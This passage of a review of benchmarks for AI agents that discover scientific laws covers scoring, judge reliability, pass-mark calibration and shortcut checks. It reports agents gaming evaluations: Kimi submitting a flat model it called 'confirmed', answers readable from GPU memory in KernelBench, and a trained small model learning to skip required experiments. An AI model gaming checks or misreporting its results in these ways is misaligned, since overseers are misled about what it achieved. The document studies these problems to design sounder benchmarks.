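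## Scoring the submitted model and finding out why it failed

After an agent has used up its budget and submitted a model, the benchmark has to score it. Suppose the chemist's reaction really does level off, with $v = 10S/(5+S)$, and an agent submits $v = 9(1 - e^{-S/6})$. In both formulas the speed depends only on $S$, rises quickly at first and then levels off. The agent's predictions are within 11% of the truth between $S = 5$ and $S = 50$, but 24% too low at $S = 0.1$. Depending on the scoring method, this submission could get full, partial or no marks.

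| Scoring method | Result for the agent's formula | What it rewards wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the true structure | Full marks, since speed depends on $S$ | The right connections with the wrong equations | Models with other connections that behave almost identically |
| Match the formula | Zero | Wrong formulas that a lenient judge accepts | Close approximations, and correct formulas in unusual notation |
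| Predict held-out experiments | Good or bad, depending on the values of $S$ tested | Flexible curves, if the tests resemble the agent's own data | Whether the mechanism is right |
| Judge a written explanation | Probably high, for "rises, then levels off" | Vague statements that are true of many laws | Wrong numbers, and good models with poor explanations |

### Matching the structure

Like SciGym's reaction scores, the 45 gene regulation tasks in *LLM-AutoSciLab* use structure matching. The agent turns genes up or down, watches how the others respond, and submits a network showing which genes activate or repress which.

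A method can score well on individual links and still get the whole network wrong. The best method scored 72% (F1) on links but got the whole network right in only 31% of tasks. GIES, an older method that doesn't choose its own experiments, scored 56% on links and recovered 7% of the networks.

A submitted model can have a perfect structure but poor equations. In one *Unsatz* world with 12 connected nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all 16 connections. Astra wrote nonlinear equations for them and passed with an error of 0.094. DeepSeek wrote linear equations and failed with an error of 0.97, almost ten times the maximum allowed to pass.

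### Matching the formula

A scorer can't compare formulas as text, because $10S/(5+S)$ and $10 - 50/(5+S)$ are the same law. *ERBench* (2026), a test suite for equation-finding methods, uses algebra software to check whether the difference or ratio of two formulas simplifies to a constant. The software can miss a true match if it fails to simplify the expression, but it never accepts a false one. Plugging in numbers can accept a false match, but it is much faster, taking 0.03 seconds per pair compared with 2.55. Neither method made a mistake on test pairs built from well-known physics formulas. The rule is lenient, since it counts both $2v$ and $v + 5$ as matches for $v$.

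An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a near miss. *SymbolicArena* (2026) gives 1 for an equivalent formula and otherwise

$$0.5\,(S_{\text{tree}} \cdot F_v \cdot F_o)^{1/3}$$

where $S_{\text{tree}}$ measures how similar the two formulas are when drawn as trees of operations, and $F_v$ and $F_o$ measure the overlap in their variables and operators. Partial credit of this kind works badly with altered laws. For NewtonBench's altered law of gravity, an agent could submit the inverse-square law from memory. That formula has all the right variables and operators, so if the trees are 90% similar, the agent scores 0.48 without having learned anything from its experiments.

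### Language models as judges of formulas

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two formulas are equivalent, and these judges usually agree with people. Shojaee and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators on 123 of 130 problems (94.6%). For *LLM-ACES* (2026), a method that finds equations for systems that change over time, Claude Opus 4.6 matched a manual review 98.4% of the time. NewtonBench's judge did about as well.

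Even when a judge agrees with people 95% of the time, an agent's score can be far off. Suppose an agent gets 10 formulas out of 100 right and the judge makes five mistakes. The agent scores 15% if all five are wrong acceptances and 5% if all five are wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances may be more common. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of maths and general reasoning, they made up 60–65% of the top three judges' errors. If formula judges behave similarly, they inflate the scores of weak agents most, because weak agents submit more wrong formulas.

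The instructions to the judge matter too. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found from the logs of its GPT-5 judge that the judge often changed the constants in the true equation before comparing, and added a line to the prompt to prevent this.

Papers also use the name "symbolic accuracy" for different tests. Shojaee and colleagues' test ignores the values of constants, whereas the GPT-4o-mini judge in *Think like a Scientist* (2026) allows small mismatches in the coefficients. The judge in LLM-ACES ignores coefficients but not exponents. A judge that also ignored exponents would accept the inverse-square law as a match for the altered law of gravity.

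*SR-Scientist* (2025) reduces the risk by running its judge ten times and sending every split vote to a person. In a trial on 121 cases, unanimous verdicts matched human judgments 98.3% of the time. A designer could also accept every match that algebra software confirms and use the judge only for the rest.

Raw agreement is even less informative for grades with several levels. Huang and colleagues instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their judge of hidden structure had a kappa of 0.84 with the majority view of five experts, about the same as the agreement among the experts.

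### Predicting held-out experiments

*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) argues for scoring predictions because real research rarely has a known correct formula, and different formulas can give nearly identical predictions when the data are limited and noisy. One of the paper's scores is the share of predictions within 10% of the true value. On this measure, the agent's exponential law would do well if the tests covered $S = 20$ to $50$ and very badly if they covered $S = 0.1$ to $1$.

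Tests close to the agent's own data therefore reward curve fitting. LLM-AutoSciLab reports that PySR, a program that searches for formulas without a language model, made accurate predictions for 74.5% of the laws on NewtonBench but found the right formula for only 24.1%. In one case, it added a sine term that the true law doesn't contain.

Small errors can also build up in systems that change over time. If a population grows exponentially at a rate of 1 and a model uses 1.01, the rate is only 1% off, but after 100 units of time the predicted population is 2.7 times the true one. *Think like a Scientist* therefore scores long simulations as well as individual points.

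A formula can predict well without making scientific sense. Huang and colleagues checked formulas against requirements from the research literature, such as staying positive or approaching a known limit. When they compared pairs of models on the same problem, the model with the better fit also had the more valid formula only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

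### Judging an explanation

BoxingGym and DiscoverPhysics both score written explanations. *Beyond Equation Search* (2026) grades the agent's report on whether it identifies which variables matter, the direction of their effects and what happens in extreme conditions. It separately grades whether the agent's own experiments support these claims, so a lucky guess can't score high on both. It also scores the equation's numerical error separately, which matters because "the force weakens with distance" is true of both the inverse-square law and the altered one.

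### How Unsatz works

*Unsatz*, by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun, scores only predictions, but on tests very different from the agent's data. The name comes from *ansatz*, a physicist's word for the assumed form of a model. Most equation-finding benchmarks supply much of this form by listing the variables. In *Unsatz*, the agent has to decide what the variables are and how they interact.

A generator writes each hidden system, or "world", as a small program from a private random seed. There are four worlds in each of 20 domains, including chemical kinetics, ecology, networks and waves. In one ecology world, the agent can measure two populations and set the rate of a nutrient feed. The world also contains two resources, but the agent can't see them directly and isn't told how many there are. Each population grows on one resource, which the *other* population uses up, so the populations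 compete only through the resources.

Of the 80 worlds, 35 have at least one unmeasured variable like these. Some have sensors that distort their readings, and some also have up to two extra channels that contain only noise or a copy of another signal. The prompt warns that such channels may exist.

Worlds that change over time offer up to seven types of experiment. These are the prices in the ecology world, where the agent has a budget of 243:

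| Experiment | Price | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 2 | Normal behaviour |
| Run from chosen starting populations | 3 | How behaviour depends on the start |
| Sudden change to one population | 6 | How a disturbance spreads and fades |
| Holding one population fixed | 8 | How it affects the other without feedback |
| Run at a different feed rate | 10 | How the input acts |
| Run over a wider range or a longer time | 14 | Saturation and slow depletion |
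| Exact value of one unmeasured variable | 15 | Whether the variable exists, and its value at one moment |

If the agent asks for a third unmeasured variable in this world, it gets nothing back but still loses 15. It can therefore find out how many unmeasured variables there are.

The agent writes its model in the same programming language as the worlds, leaving the coefficients blank. A fitting program, the same one for every agent, then searches from six starting points for the coefficients that best match all the data the agent has obtained. It reports the training error, which measures how far the fitted model is from those data. The agent can run the fitting program as often as it likes but can't run any code of its own.

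Software that knows the true program sets the budget by finding the cheapest set of experiments from which the fitting program can recover a good model. The agent gets between 2.5 and 4 times the cost of that set. In the ecology world, the cheapest set therefore cost between 61 and 97. This calculation starts the fitting program at the true coefficients, so it guarantees only that an agent can succeed if it finds the right structure and a good starting point.

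The benchmark tests the final program on three kinds of hidden experiment:

- runs with starting conditions or inputs outside the ordinary range
- interventions, including some that the agent could not buy
- runs several times longer than the standard one (ten times longer in many worlds)

The scorer starts with an error for each channel $j$ in each test $e$:

$$\text{error}_{ej} = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{ej}}{n_j}$$

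RMSE (root-mean-square error) measures how far the prediction typically is from the true, noise-free value over a run. The scorer divides it by $n_j$, the channel's spread across tests of the same kind (its standard deviation plus 5% of its average size). For example, if a channel tracks a population with a spread of 2 and the RMSE is 0.3, that channel's error is 0.15.

Averaging these errors over all the tests of one kind and all the real channels gives one number for each kind of test. The final error is the worst of the three:

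$$E = \max(E_1, E_2, E_3)$$

The model passes if $E$ is below 0.1. For the 16 worlds with random behaviour, a different score compares the predicted range of outcomes with the true one.

### Results on Unsatz

| Worlds solved | All (80) | Changing over time (36) | Also varying in space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
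| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Classical and neural baselines together | 14 of 64 | 3 | 1 | 10 | Not tested |

Astra solved 12 worlds that Fable didn't, and Fable solved two that Astra didn't, so Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The totals depend heavily on the mix of domains. Across all nine agents, 34 of 36 attempts succeeded on systems of reacting and spreading chemicals, but only one of 36 succeeded on kinetics.

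On the 64 worlds without random behaviour, Astra solved 39 and Fable 31, compared with 14 for nine baseline methods combined. The baselines couldn't choose experiments, but they had several attempts at each world, with up to three different datasets, including the data Astra had collected. PySR solved 5 of 40 worlds with Astra's data, while Astra solved 17 of them. The baselines matched the two leading agents only on static and causal worlds, where the task is close to ordinary curve fitting.

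**Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program.** Some of these differences may be only in notation, but 105 of the passing programs lacked a function that the true program used, such as an exponential or a sine, and could not express it exactly. A benchmark that required matching terms would have failed nearly all of the programs that predicted well.

However, some of these programs are wrong about things a scientist would care about. Astra passed the ecology world with an error of 0.091, but in its program both species use up both resources, so an ecologist who relied on it would be wrong about how the species compete.

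### The exchange test

An agent can fail because it ran the wrong experiments or because it wrote the wrong model. Ji and colleagues separated these causes by combining one agent's data with another model's structure.

1. They took the data that each failing agent had bought by the time of its final submission.
2. They gave the fitting program the true structure, with blank coefficients, and fitted it to those data. The result passed the hidden tests in 268 of 490 failures (55%).
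3. They repeated the fit starting from the true coefficients. This rescued another 180 cases. In the remaining 42, the data did not determine the coefficients well enough.
4. In worlds that Astra had solved, they fitted Astra's structure to the failing agents' data. It passed in 193 of 210 cases.
5. They then did the reverse and fitted the failing agents' structures to Astra's data. Only 11 of 197 passed. (The other 13 failing agents had no final program.)

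In most failures, the agent's data were good enough for a correct structure, and the structure it submitted would have failed even with better data. The successful agents' data were only slightly better by the same measure, with the true structure passing in 61% of cases at step 2.

The failing agents may still have chosen their experiments poorly, because data can be sufficient to fit a known structure without being sufficient to discover it. If the chemist already knows that speed is proportional to concentration, one reading gives the constant, but that reading alone couldn't have shown that the relationship was a straight line. More revealing experiments might have led some of these agents to a better structure.

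Some agents may also have discarded the correct structure because the fitting program fit it poorly. In the 180 cases at step 3, the true structure failed from random starting points, so an agent that proposed it could have seen a poor fit. Ji and colleagues reran the fitting program on 248 failed final models with a much larger computing budget, and none passed. That shows the submitted structures were wrong, but the test didn't include correct structures that an agent had tried and dropped.

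Finally, the agents couldn't run code. An agent with Python could plot its model's errors, estimate rates of change from the data, or run PySR for ideas. Agents without these tools struggled to find the right structure, but the experiments didn't test how much ordinary scientific software would help.

A separate experiment supports the view that structure was the main obstacle. Ji and colleagues tested agents on a new world that shared a mechanism with an earlier one. Agents that had a correct program for the earlier world, either their own or one they were given, solved the new one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for the others. On control worlds without the shared mechanism, a correct program gave no clear benefit.

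### A better fit and a worse model

In another ecology world, DeepSeek made its model worse by fitting the training data more closely. It used eight runs and submitted several programs. Between the first program and the last, the error on those eight runs fell by 76%, while the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

The first program's equation for the second population, $b$, included the term $-0.054b^3$, which stops large populations from growing forever. DeepSeek replaced it with a term that depends on the feed rate. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation was

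$$\frac{db}{dt} = -0.427b + 0.441b^2$$

At $b = 0.5$, the population shrinks by about 0.10 per unit of time. The two terms cancel at about $b = 0.97$, and above that the population grows faster and faster. Starting from $b = 2$, it would become infinite after about 1.6 units of time, well before the end of a standard run, which lasts 8 units.

None of the low-feed runs DeepSeek had bought reached 0.97, so the training error did not reveal the problem. One hidden test had a higher feed rate, which moved the tipping point to 1.8, but it started both populations near 7.3, so the predicted population still exploded.

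The rules allowed an experiment that would have exposed the mistake, a run at the lowest feed rate starting at $b = 1.25$. DeepSeek's model predicts that the population becomes infinite before this run ends. DeepSeek had also misread one of the channels. The unmeasured variables in its program reproduced a delayed copy of the second population, and none represented a resource.

In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the agent's final program predicted worse than an earlier one. This turned a pass into a failure only seven times, because the earlier programs had usually failed too.

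Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests with fixed data. They scored the formulas that agents had tried before submitting one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried beat the one it submitted by 0.14 on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03–0.04. Some gap is unavoidable because the researchers picked the best formula using test data that the agents never saw.

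### Reruns with every variable recorded

Agents did much worse on worlds with unmeasured variables. To test whether the missing measurements were the cause, Ji and colleagues reran 18 of these worlds with every variable recorded on its own channel and everything else unchanged.

| Worlds solved, out of 18 | Some variables unmeasured | Every variable recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 |
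| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

With the extra measurements, the four agents gained ten successes and lost one. Random variation between runs should produce about as many losses as gains, so the measurements probably helped. But 55 of the 72 attempts still failed, while the same agents succeeded 75% of the time on comparable worlds that had no unmeasured variables to begin with. Most of the difficulty must come from something other than the unmeasured variables, such as more complicated equations.

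Knowing how many variables were missing didn't help much either. In the nine agents' original runs of these 18 worlds, eight of the 69 final models with the right number of unmeasured variables passed, compared with 11 of the other 93 attempts.

### Failures unrelated to the science

Some agents failed because of the programming language. In one world, agents had to predict the intensity of light under four settings. Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek all began with programs that didn't link these settings to their variables, so their models ignored the settings. Claude tested the problem on a tiny example, corrected its program and passed with an error of 0.016. Kimi blamed the fitting program and submitted a model that it called "confirmed", although the model predicted the same intensity everywhere.

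DeepSeek also made a mistake with the language's unusual rule for powers, which keep the sign of the original number, so `pow(-2, 2)` equals −4. It tried to write a bell-shaped curve, $e^{-z^2}$, which should be about 0.018 at $z = -2$, but its program gave 54.6. The prompt explained the rule, but a designer who wants to measure scientific ability has little reason to include such a rule in the language.

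Such mistakes explain only a small part of the differences between agents. The two weakest agents submitted no model, or left out a measured channel, in 9 of their 160 attempts, compared with 1 of 160 for the two strongest. That could account for at most 8 worlds of the 52-world gap between the pairs. Length limits may have mattered more for Qwen, which reached its context or output limit in 40 of its 80 attempts, so its score of 23 may understate what it could do with a longer limit.

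## Setting pass marks and closing shortcuts

Agents can also pass a benchmark for reasons unrelated to science. A clear example is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that tests whether an agent can handle requests to an airline, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than a GPT-4o agent (35%).

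An agent can take several shortcuts in a benchmark of experiments. It may already know the answer. It may find a pattern in how the original researchers collected their data that reveals which options are good. It may spread its experiments evenly over the options and rely on a curve-fitting program to work out the answer from the results. Or it may read the grader's files.

### Five checks before release

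1. **A reference solution passes.** Otherwise a low score may only mean that the task is impossible. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents work out which variables cause which, and a scripted solver attempts the same systems. On the nonlinear tasks with the smallest budget, the solver found the exact set of causes 82% of the time and the agents 9.7%. With 125 times that budget, the figures were 96.7% and 72.9%. So even the smallest budget was usually enough, and most of the agents' failures came from how they used it. The reference should see only what an agent sees. A script that knows the true system, like the one that sets the budgets in *Unsatz*, shows that the budget can be enough but not that anyone could find the answer.

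2. **An agent that does nothing fails.** This takes minutes to run and would have caught the problem in τ-bench.

3. **Methods that request no experiments fail.** These no-experiment baselines should include a simple statistical model fitted to whatever data the benchmark gives away at the start.

4. **Strategies that ignore their own results fail.** Examples are random picks, even coverage and a textbook recipe. If one of them passes, the agent never needed to let a result change its next request. A designer can also hide the results from the agent itself. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) did this in gene screens, where a language model picks genes to alter over several rounds, and every model did worse without the results. It contrasts this with an earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), in which several agents did about equally well whatever feedback they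 got.

5. **The agent cannot reach the answers or edit the records.** Zhu and colleagues describe how KernelBench, a programming benchmark, left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where an agent's code could read them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps its test data away from the tested agent and has a separate agent compute the score, without using any code that the tested agent wrote.

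These checks cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, so designers should also read the agents' transcripts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks. In one case, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It wrote out the best design, which is public, with no sign of having searched for it, and got full marks.

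### Six campaigns from published laboratory data

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) applies all five checks to six "campaigns" built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent starts with some measurements that don't count against its budget. Then, in each of three or four rounds, it orders a fixed-size batch of experiments and sees the results. It can't measure the same design twice, and its budget covers at most 11% of the available designs.

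Five campaigns use replay, in which software answers each request from a table of real measurements recorded earlier. The propylene campaign instead uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that the original researchers built after screening 300 catalysts. It predicts how a catalyst would perform, even one that nobody has made.

| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Rounds × batch | Designs on offer | Pass mark for designs found | Pass mark for ranking |
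|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | More active variants of an enzyme that cuts DNA | 4 × 96 | 20,000 | 190 hits from 175 families | 0.42 |
| Biosensor | Variants of a protein that respond to lead but not zinc | 3 × 10 | 677 | 21 hits | 0.70 |
| Propylene | Copper alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 3 × 20 | 736 | 7 hits | 0.52 |
| Suzuki | Conditions for a reaction that joins two molecules | 4 × 48 | 2,764 | 32 hits | 0.37 |
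| Oxygen evolution | Metal oxides that help release oxygen from water | 4 × 48 | 3,419 | 55 hits, counting at most 28 from any of four groups | 0.55 |
| Coercivity | Iron–cobalt–nickel alloys that resist losing their magnetism | 4 × 16 | 604 | 0.60 on a score that covers two separate peaks | 0.65 |

A hit is a design that beats a fixed threshold or ranks among the best in its group. The coercivity data come from a dataset that *Benchmarking Active Learning Strategies for Materials Optimization and Discovery* (Wang, Liang and colleagues) used to compare methods for choosing experiments.

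After the last round, the agent delivers a small program that gives any design a score. The grader uses the program to rank designs that the agent could never request. To pass, the agent must reach both the "discovery" mark for the designs it found and the "learning" mark for the program's ranking. As in SlowLab, a pass doesn't show that the agent understands the system.

Neither the discovery mark nor the prediction mark would be enough by itself. On the Suzuki campaign, Wen and Liu deliberately cheated by ordering experiments on the 192 best conditions. They got more than twice the number of hits needed, but a simple predictor fitted to those results still failed the ranking test, perhaps because it had seen no bad conditions. On coercivity, spreading the experiments evenly over low-iron alloys produced a good enough predictor but only about half of the required discovery score.

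### The ranking score

The learning mark uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. Each design has a relevance, which is usually the amount by which its true value exceeds a baseline, or zero if it doesn't. If $r_i$ is the relevance of the design that the predictor puts in place $i$, the score over the top $k$ places is

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

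where $Z_k$ is the sum that a perfect ranking would get. The logarithm makes each place worth less than the one above it.

Take three designs with relevances 3, 2 and 0, and suppose that the predictor puts them in the order 2, 0, 3. The sum is

$$\frac{2}{\log_2 2} + \frac{0}{\log_2 3} + \frac{3}{\log_2 4} = 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5$$

The perfect order 3, 2, 0 gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so the score is 3.5/4.26 = 0.82.

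That score is high for a predictor that ranked the best design last, because all three places counted and the best design still earned credit. If only the top two places counted, the score would be 2/4.26 = 0.47. In the nuclease campaign, only the top 100 of 5,000 designs count and a random ranking scores about 0.13, so a mark of 0.42 is harder to reach than it looks.

### How Wen and Liu set the marks

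Wen and Liu ran a range of scripted strategies on the real data and set each campaign's marks to meet four conditions:

- The reference solution clears both marks by at least 10%. It uses only the public data and the same lab commands as an agent.
- Every strategy that ignores its results fails on at least 90% of trial runs. For most campaigns these runs divide the data differently each time. Every method that requests no experiments fails the ranking equally often.
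- The discovery mark asks for no more than half of the hits on offer.
- The designs used for the ranking include enough good ones to fill the top places.

A pass therefore means that an agent outperformed certain scripts and nearly matched another, not that 21 lead sensors would satisfy a laboratory.

Wen and Liu spent most of their effort closing shortcuts in the data. The biosensor researchers had improved their protein over several rounds, using a model to pick the later variants. Wen and Liu found that they could rank those later variants by counting how many of six positions in the protein each one changed. This scored 0.729 without any new measurements, so they took the test designs only from the first round. In the nuclease data, they removed two columns that nearly revealed the answers. One gave the round in which a variant was made, and later rounds contained more active variants.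 The other named the sub-library, and the share of hits ranged from 0.5% to 76% across sub-libraries.

Prior knowledge gave agents a shortcut in the coercivity campaign. The source paper points to alloys of about half cobalt and half nickel, and an agent that orders the 64 alloys nearest to that mixture finds 39 of the best 60. Wen and Liu therefore based half of the discovery score on the peak that the agent covers worst. An agent that finds only the well-known peak now scores at most 0.25, and it needs 0.60 to pass. Wen and Liu made a similar change to the Suzuki campaign, where some pairs of molecules react easily under almost any conditions. A condition now counts as a hit only if it is among the 24 best for its own pair.

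Not everything met the conditions. Wen and Liu acknowledge that they set the coercivity mark at 60% of a perfect discovery score because the best fixed rule would have passed at 50%. The Suzuki calibration holds only for the free data they released, and simple baselines rival the reference on three alternative sets. In the oxygen campaign, the reference passes with only 6 of 12 orderings of the catalogue, including the released one, because the order determines which of several equally distant designs it tries first. This makes the reference look fragile, but it doesn't mean the mark is too high, since GPT-6 Astra beat the discovery mark there by 64–85% in its three attempts.

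In the biosensor campaign, a script that orders the variants with the most combined changes and ignores the results still finds enough hits to reach the discovery mark. It normally fails the ranking mark, although it passed both on 2 of 30 divisions of the data. The agents may have noticed the same pattern. In the trials that passed, 70% of the first batch were hits, compared with about 9% for random picks, and the agents chose that batch before seeing any results of their own. Some of their success at finding designs must therefore come from the catalogue, the free data or prior knowledge. The ranking mark is better protected, since none of the five methods without measurements typically scored above 0.03.

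### Results and what one pass rate hides

Wen and Liu gave each of ten models three attempts at each campaign. Only 51 of the 180 trials passed. The counts below are out of 18 trials per model.

| | Passed both | Reached the discovery mark | Reached the learning mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 (72%) | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 (67%) | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 (44%) | 11 | 11 |
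| Muse Wonder | 7 (39%) | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 (28%) | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 (11%) | 5 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 (11%) | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1 (6%) | 7 | 2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 (6%) | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 129 failed trials, 29 missed only the discovery mark, 34 missed only the learning mark, and 66 missed both. Nearly half therefore met one of the two marks.

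The combined rate does not show this. Luna passed more than twice as often as Sonnet, at about the same cost. But Sonnet delivered a good enough predictor in 11 trials and Luna in only 6, so a laboratory that wanted a predictor would do better to pick Sonnet. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet found 195 hits and its ranking score was 0.512, well above the mark. It failed because most of those hits were near-copies of each other and came from only 142 families, when it needed 175.

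Agents also tend to miss different marks in different campaigns. In the propylene campaign, 19 of the 24 failures missed only the learning mark. The same was true of 13 of the 17 failures in the oxygen campaign, where the agent has to rank mixtures of four metals after measuring only mixtures of two or three. But in the biosensor campaign, 14 of the 23 failures missed only the discovery mark. A benchmark with more campaigns like the biosensor one would favour a different set of models.

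A pass mark also turns small differences into large ones. Five of the biosensor trials had a good enough predictor but ended with 19 hits, two short of the mark. If the mark had been 19, then 12 of the 30 trials would have passed instead of 7, and Opus 5.5 would have had one success there instead of none. Wen and Liu publish both scores for every trial, which lets a reader check how close each failure was. (With only three attempts per campaign, chance also matters a lot.)

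The models ran in different harnesses, mostly ones made by their own developers, so the table compares combinations of model and harness. Astra's 18 trials cost $190, or $14.63 per pass, and Luna's cost $7, or $1.38 per pass.

### What replay can and cannot answer

Replay gives an agent real measurements, including the real system's oddities, so no designer has to guess how a magnetic alloy behaves. But the agent can only choose from experiments that somebody has already done. It can't try a temperature between two recorded ones or add a control that the original team left out. Published data also bring back the problem of memorisation. Agents in Autonomous Science Bench can search the web. Wen and Liu block the known sources of the answers, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

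A surrogate model can return results for more requests, but those results may be wrong where it had little training data. The propylene campaign therefore offers only alloys that are at least 95% copper, where the surrogate interpolates between measured catalysts.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) is designed to give agents more freedom while staying close to real data. Its 52 tasks come from real laboratory records. The tested agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a second AI agent with the laboratory's full files works out the result. The second agent looks up the reading if the laboratory did that experiment, and otherwise runs a small program fitted to the laboratory's data.

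Simply asking a language model to simulate the laboratory doesn't work. When Wan and Zhu repeated requests that the real laboratories had made, a model that saw only the task description gave results that deviated from the record 41% of the time. Giving it the raw files reduced this to 14%, and the full system, with its tools and programs, reduced it to 2%. To test predictions for experiments outside the record, they hid some real measurements from three tasks and predicted them. The median error was 2.47% for conditions beyond the remaining data. Errors could be larger on the other tasks.

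Wan and Zhu ran most of the same checks. Replaying an expert's route from the record scores 97.8 out of 100 on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model passed no tasks when they had no budget for experiments. Wan and Zhu also tested more directly for reliance on memory, using a method for replayed data that is similar to altering a law in physics tasks. They left the agent's starting files unchanged but altered the underlying facts in the laboratory, so an agent that remembered the published study would give the wrong answer. In 8 of the 10 altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new facts.

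The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 on the benchmark, and the others ranged from 5.4 to 40.2. A risk specific to this design is that the agent playing the laboratory could reveal the hidden answer, which it needs to give consistent readings. An audit of 7,808 replies found one leak that the judge had missed, in a run that scored zero anyway.

### Openhagen Worlds

Lorup generates systems with a program, so he can run his checks at all 178 levels of difficulty in *Openhagen Worlds*. Besides the 75% minimum for a scripted solver, which he calls the oracle, each level had to meet two limits on 64 sample systems before he admitted it. The best plausible strategy that doesn't reason from its results could succeed on at most 25% of them, and each known shortcut, such as submitting the correct answer to a different system, could succeed on at most 35%.

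For example, in one of the easiest levels, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent has five tests to find it. It can test a mixture of any samples. Each test has two possible results, so five tests can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 cases, which is just enough if the agent halves the remaining samples every time. An agent that tests five samples one by one and then guesses succeeds in 6 cases out of 32, or 19%. Lorup measured the same rate for the strategy without reasoning at this level.

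He also tested a script that runs the allowed experiments in a fixed order and leaves the analysis to the oracle. It succeeded at least 98% of the time on tasks about telling four mechanisms apart, so those tasks test analysis but hardly test the choice of experiments. On tasks about finding a hidden rule for number triples, the script succeeded only 2–28% of the time, so the choice of experiments matters for those tasks.

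The harder levels include campaigns in which the agent must answer up to eight or more questions about one system, and a single wrong answer fails the whole campaign. These are the results on 84 of the harder tasks:

| | All 84 tasks | The 14 longest campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort | 32 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | 57 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 | 8 |
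| Oracle | 79 | 13 |

The same DeepSeek model solved 25 more tasks when it could think for longer. At the default setting, an output length limit cut off 27% of its decisions on the harder levels, so the limit caused much of its apparent weakness. Lorup had also adjusted these levels to be hard for this model, which makes the comparison with Sol somewhat unfair.

Lorup then looked for ways to make the tasks harder for Sol. Adding more hidden structure to a single question did little, and Sol solved 7 or 8 out of 8. Longer campaigns were much harder. In a 20-stage campaign about counterfeit coins, Sol solved 1 of 8 and the oracle solved all 8. The long campaigns show only recent results and give the agent a notebook, and Sol failed mostly because it hadn't written down readings it needed later. Keeping good records is part of science, but a test that is hard for this reason measures less well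 whether an agent can choose experiments.

Lorup built the suite mainly to train small models, and so far the gains are modest. He had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt the tasks repeatedly, then trained it on its successful attempts and some by larger models. Its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8% on the twelve main families of tasks used in training. On three families that he kept out of training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, though one of the three didn't improve. Part of the gain came from producing readable replies rather than from better reasoning. The largest improvement, from 33% to 80%, was on the contaminated-sample tasks, where the untrained model had ended 59% of its attempts with replies that the software couldn't read as an action.

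In a separate study, Lorup used reinforcement learning to train a version of the same model on tasks about replicating laboratory results. The model's score on new tasks of that kind rose from 22% to 72%. On a broader test of data analysis, the trained model finished more questions in the required format but was no more accurate on the questions that both versions answered.

Training also revealed a problem with the 35% limit. In one family, the agent has to estimate the joint effect of several variables, which it can do properly only by intervening on them. Estimates from the data supplied at the start are close enough to pass 7–16% of the time, well within the limit. But the small model's success rate in this family was only 11%, so the shortcut worked about as well as anything else it tried. It answered without intervening in 5 of 23 attempts before training and in 19 of 24 afterwards,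 while its success rate hardly changed. Lorup recommends checking the record of experiments as well as the answer, and training on a success only if the agent ran the experiment the question calls for.

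## Checking whether agents reason from the evidence they collect

The score alone would not have shown that Lorup's small model had largely stopped experimenting in one family of tasks.

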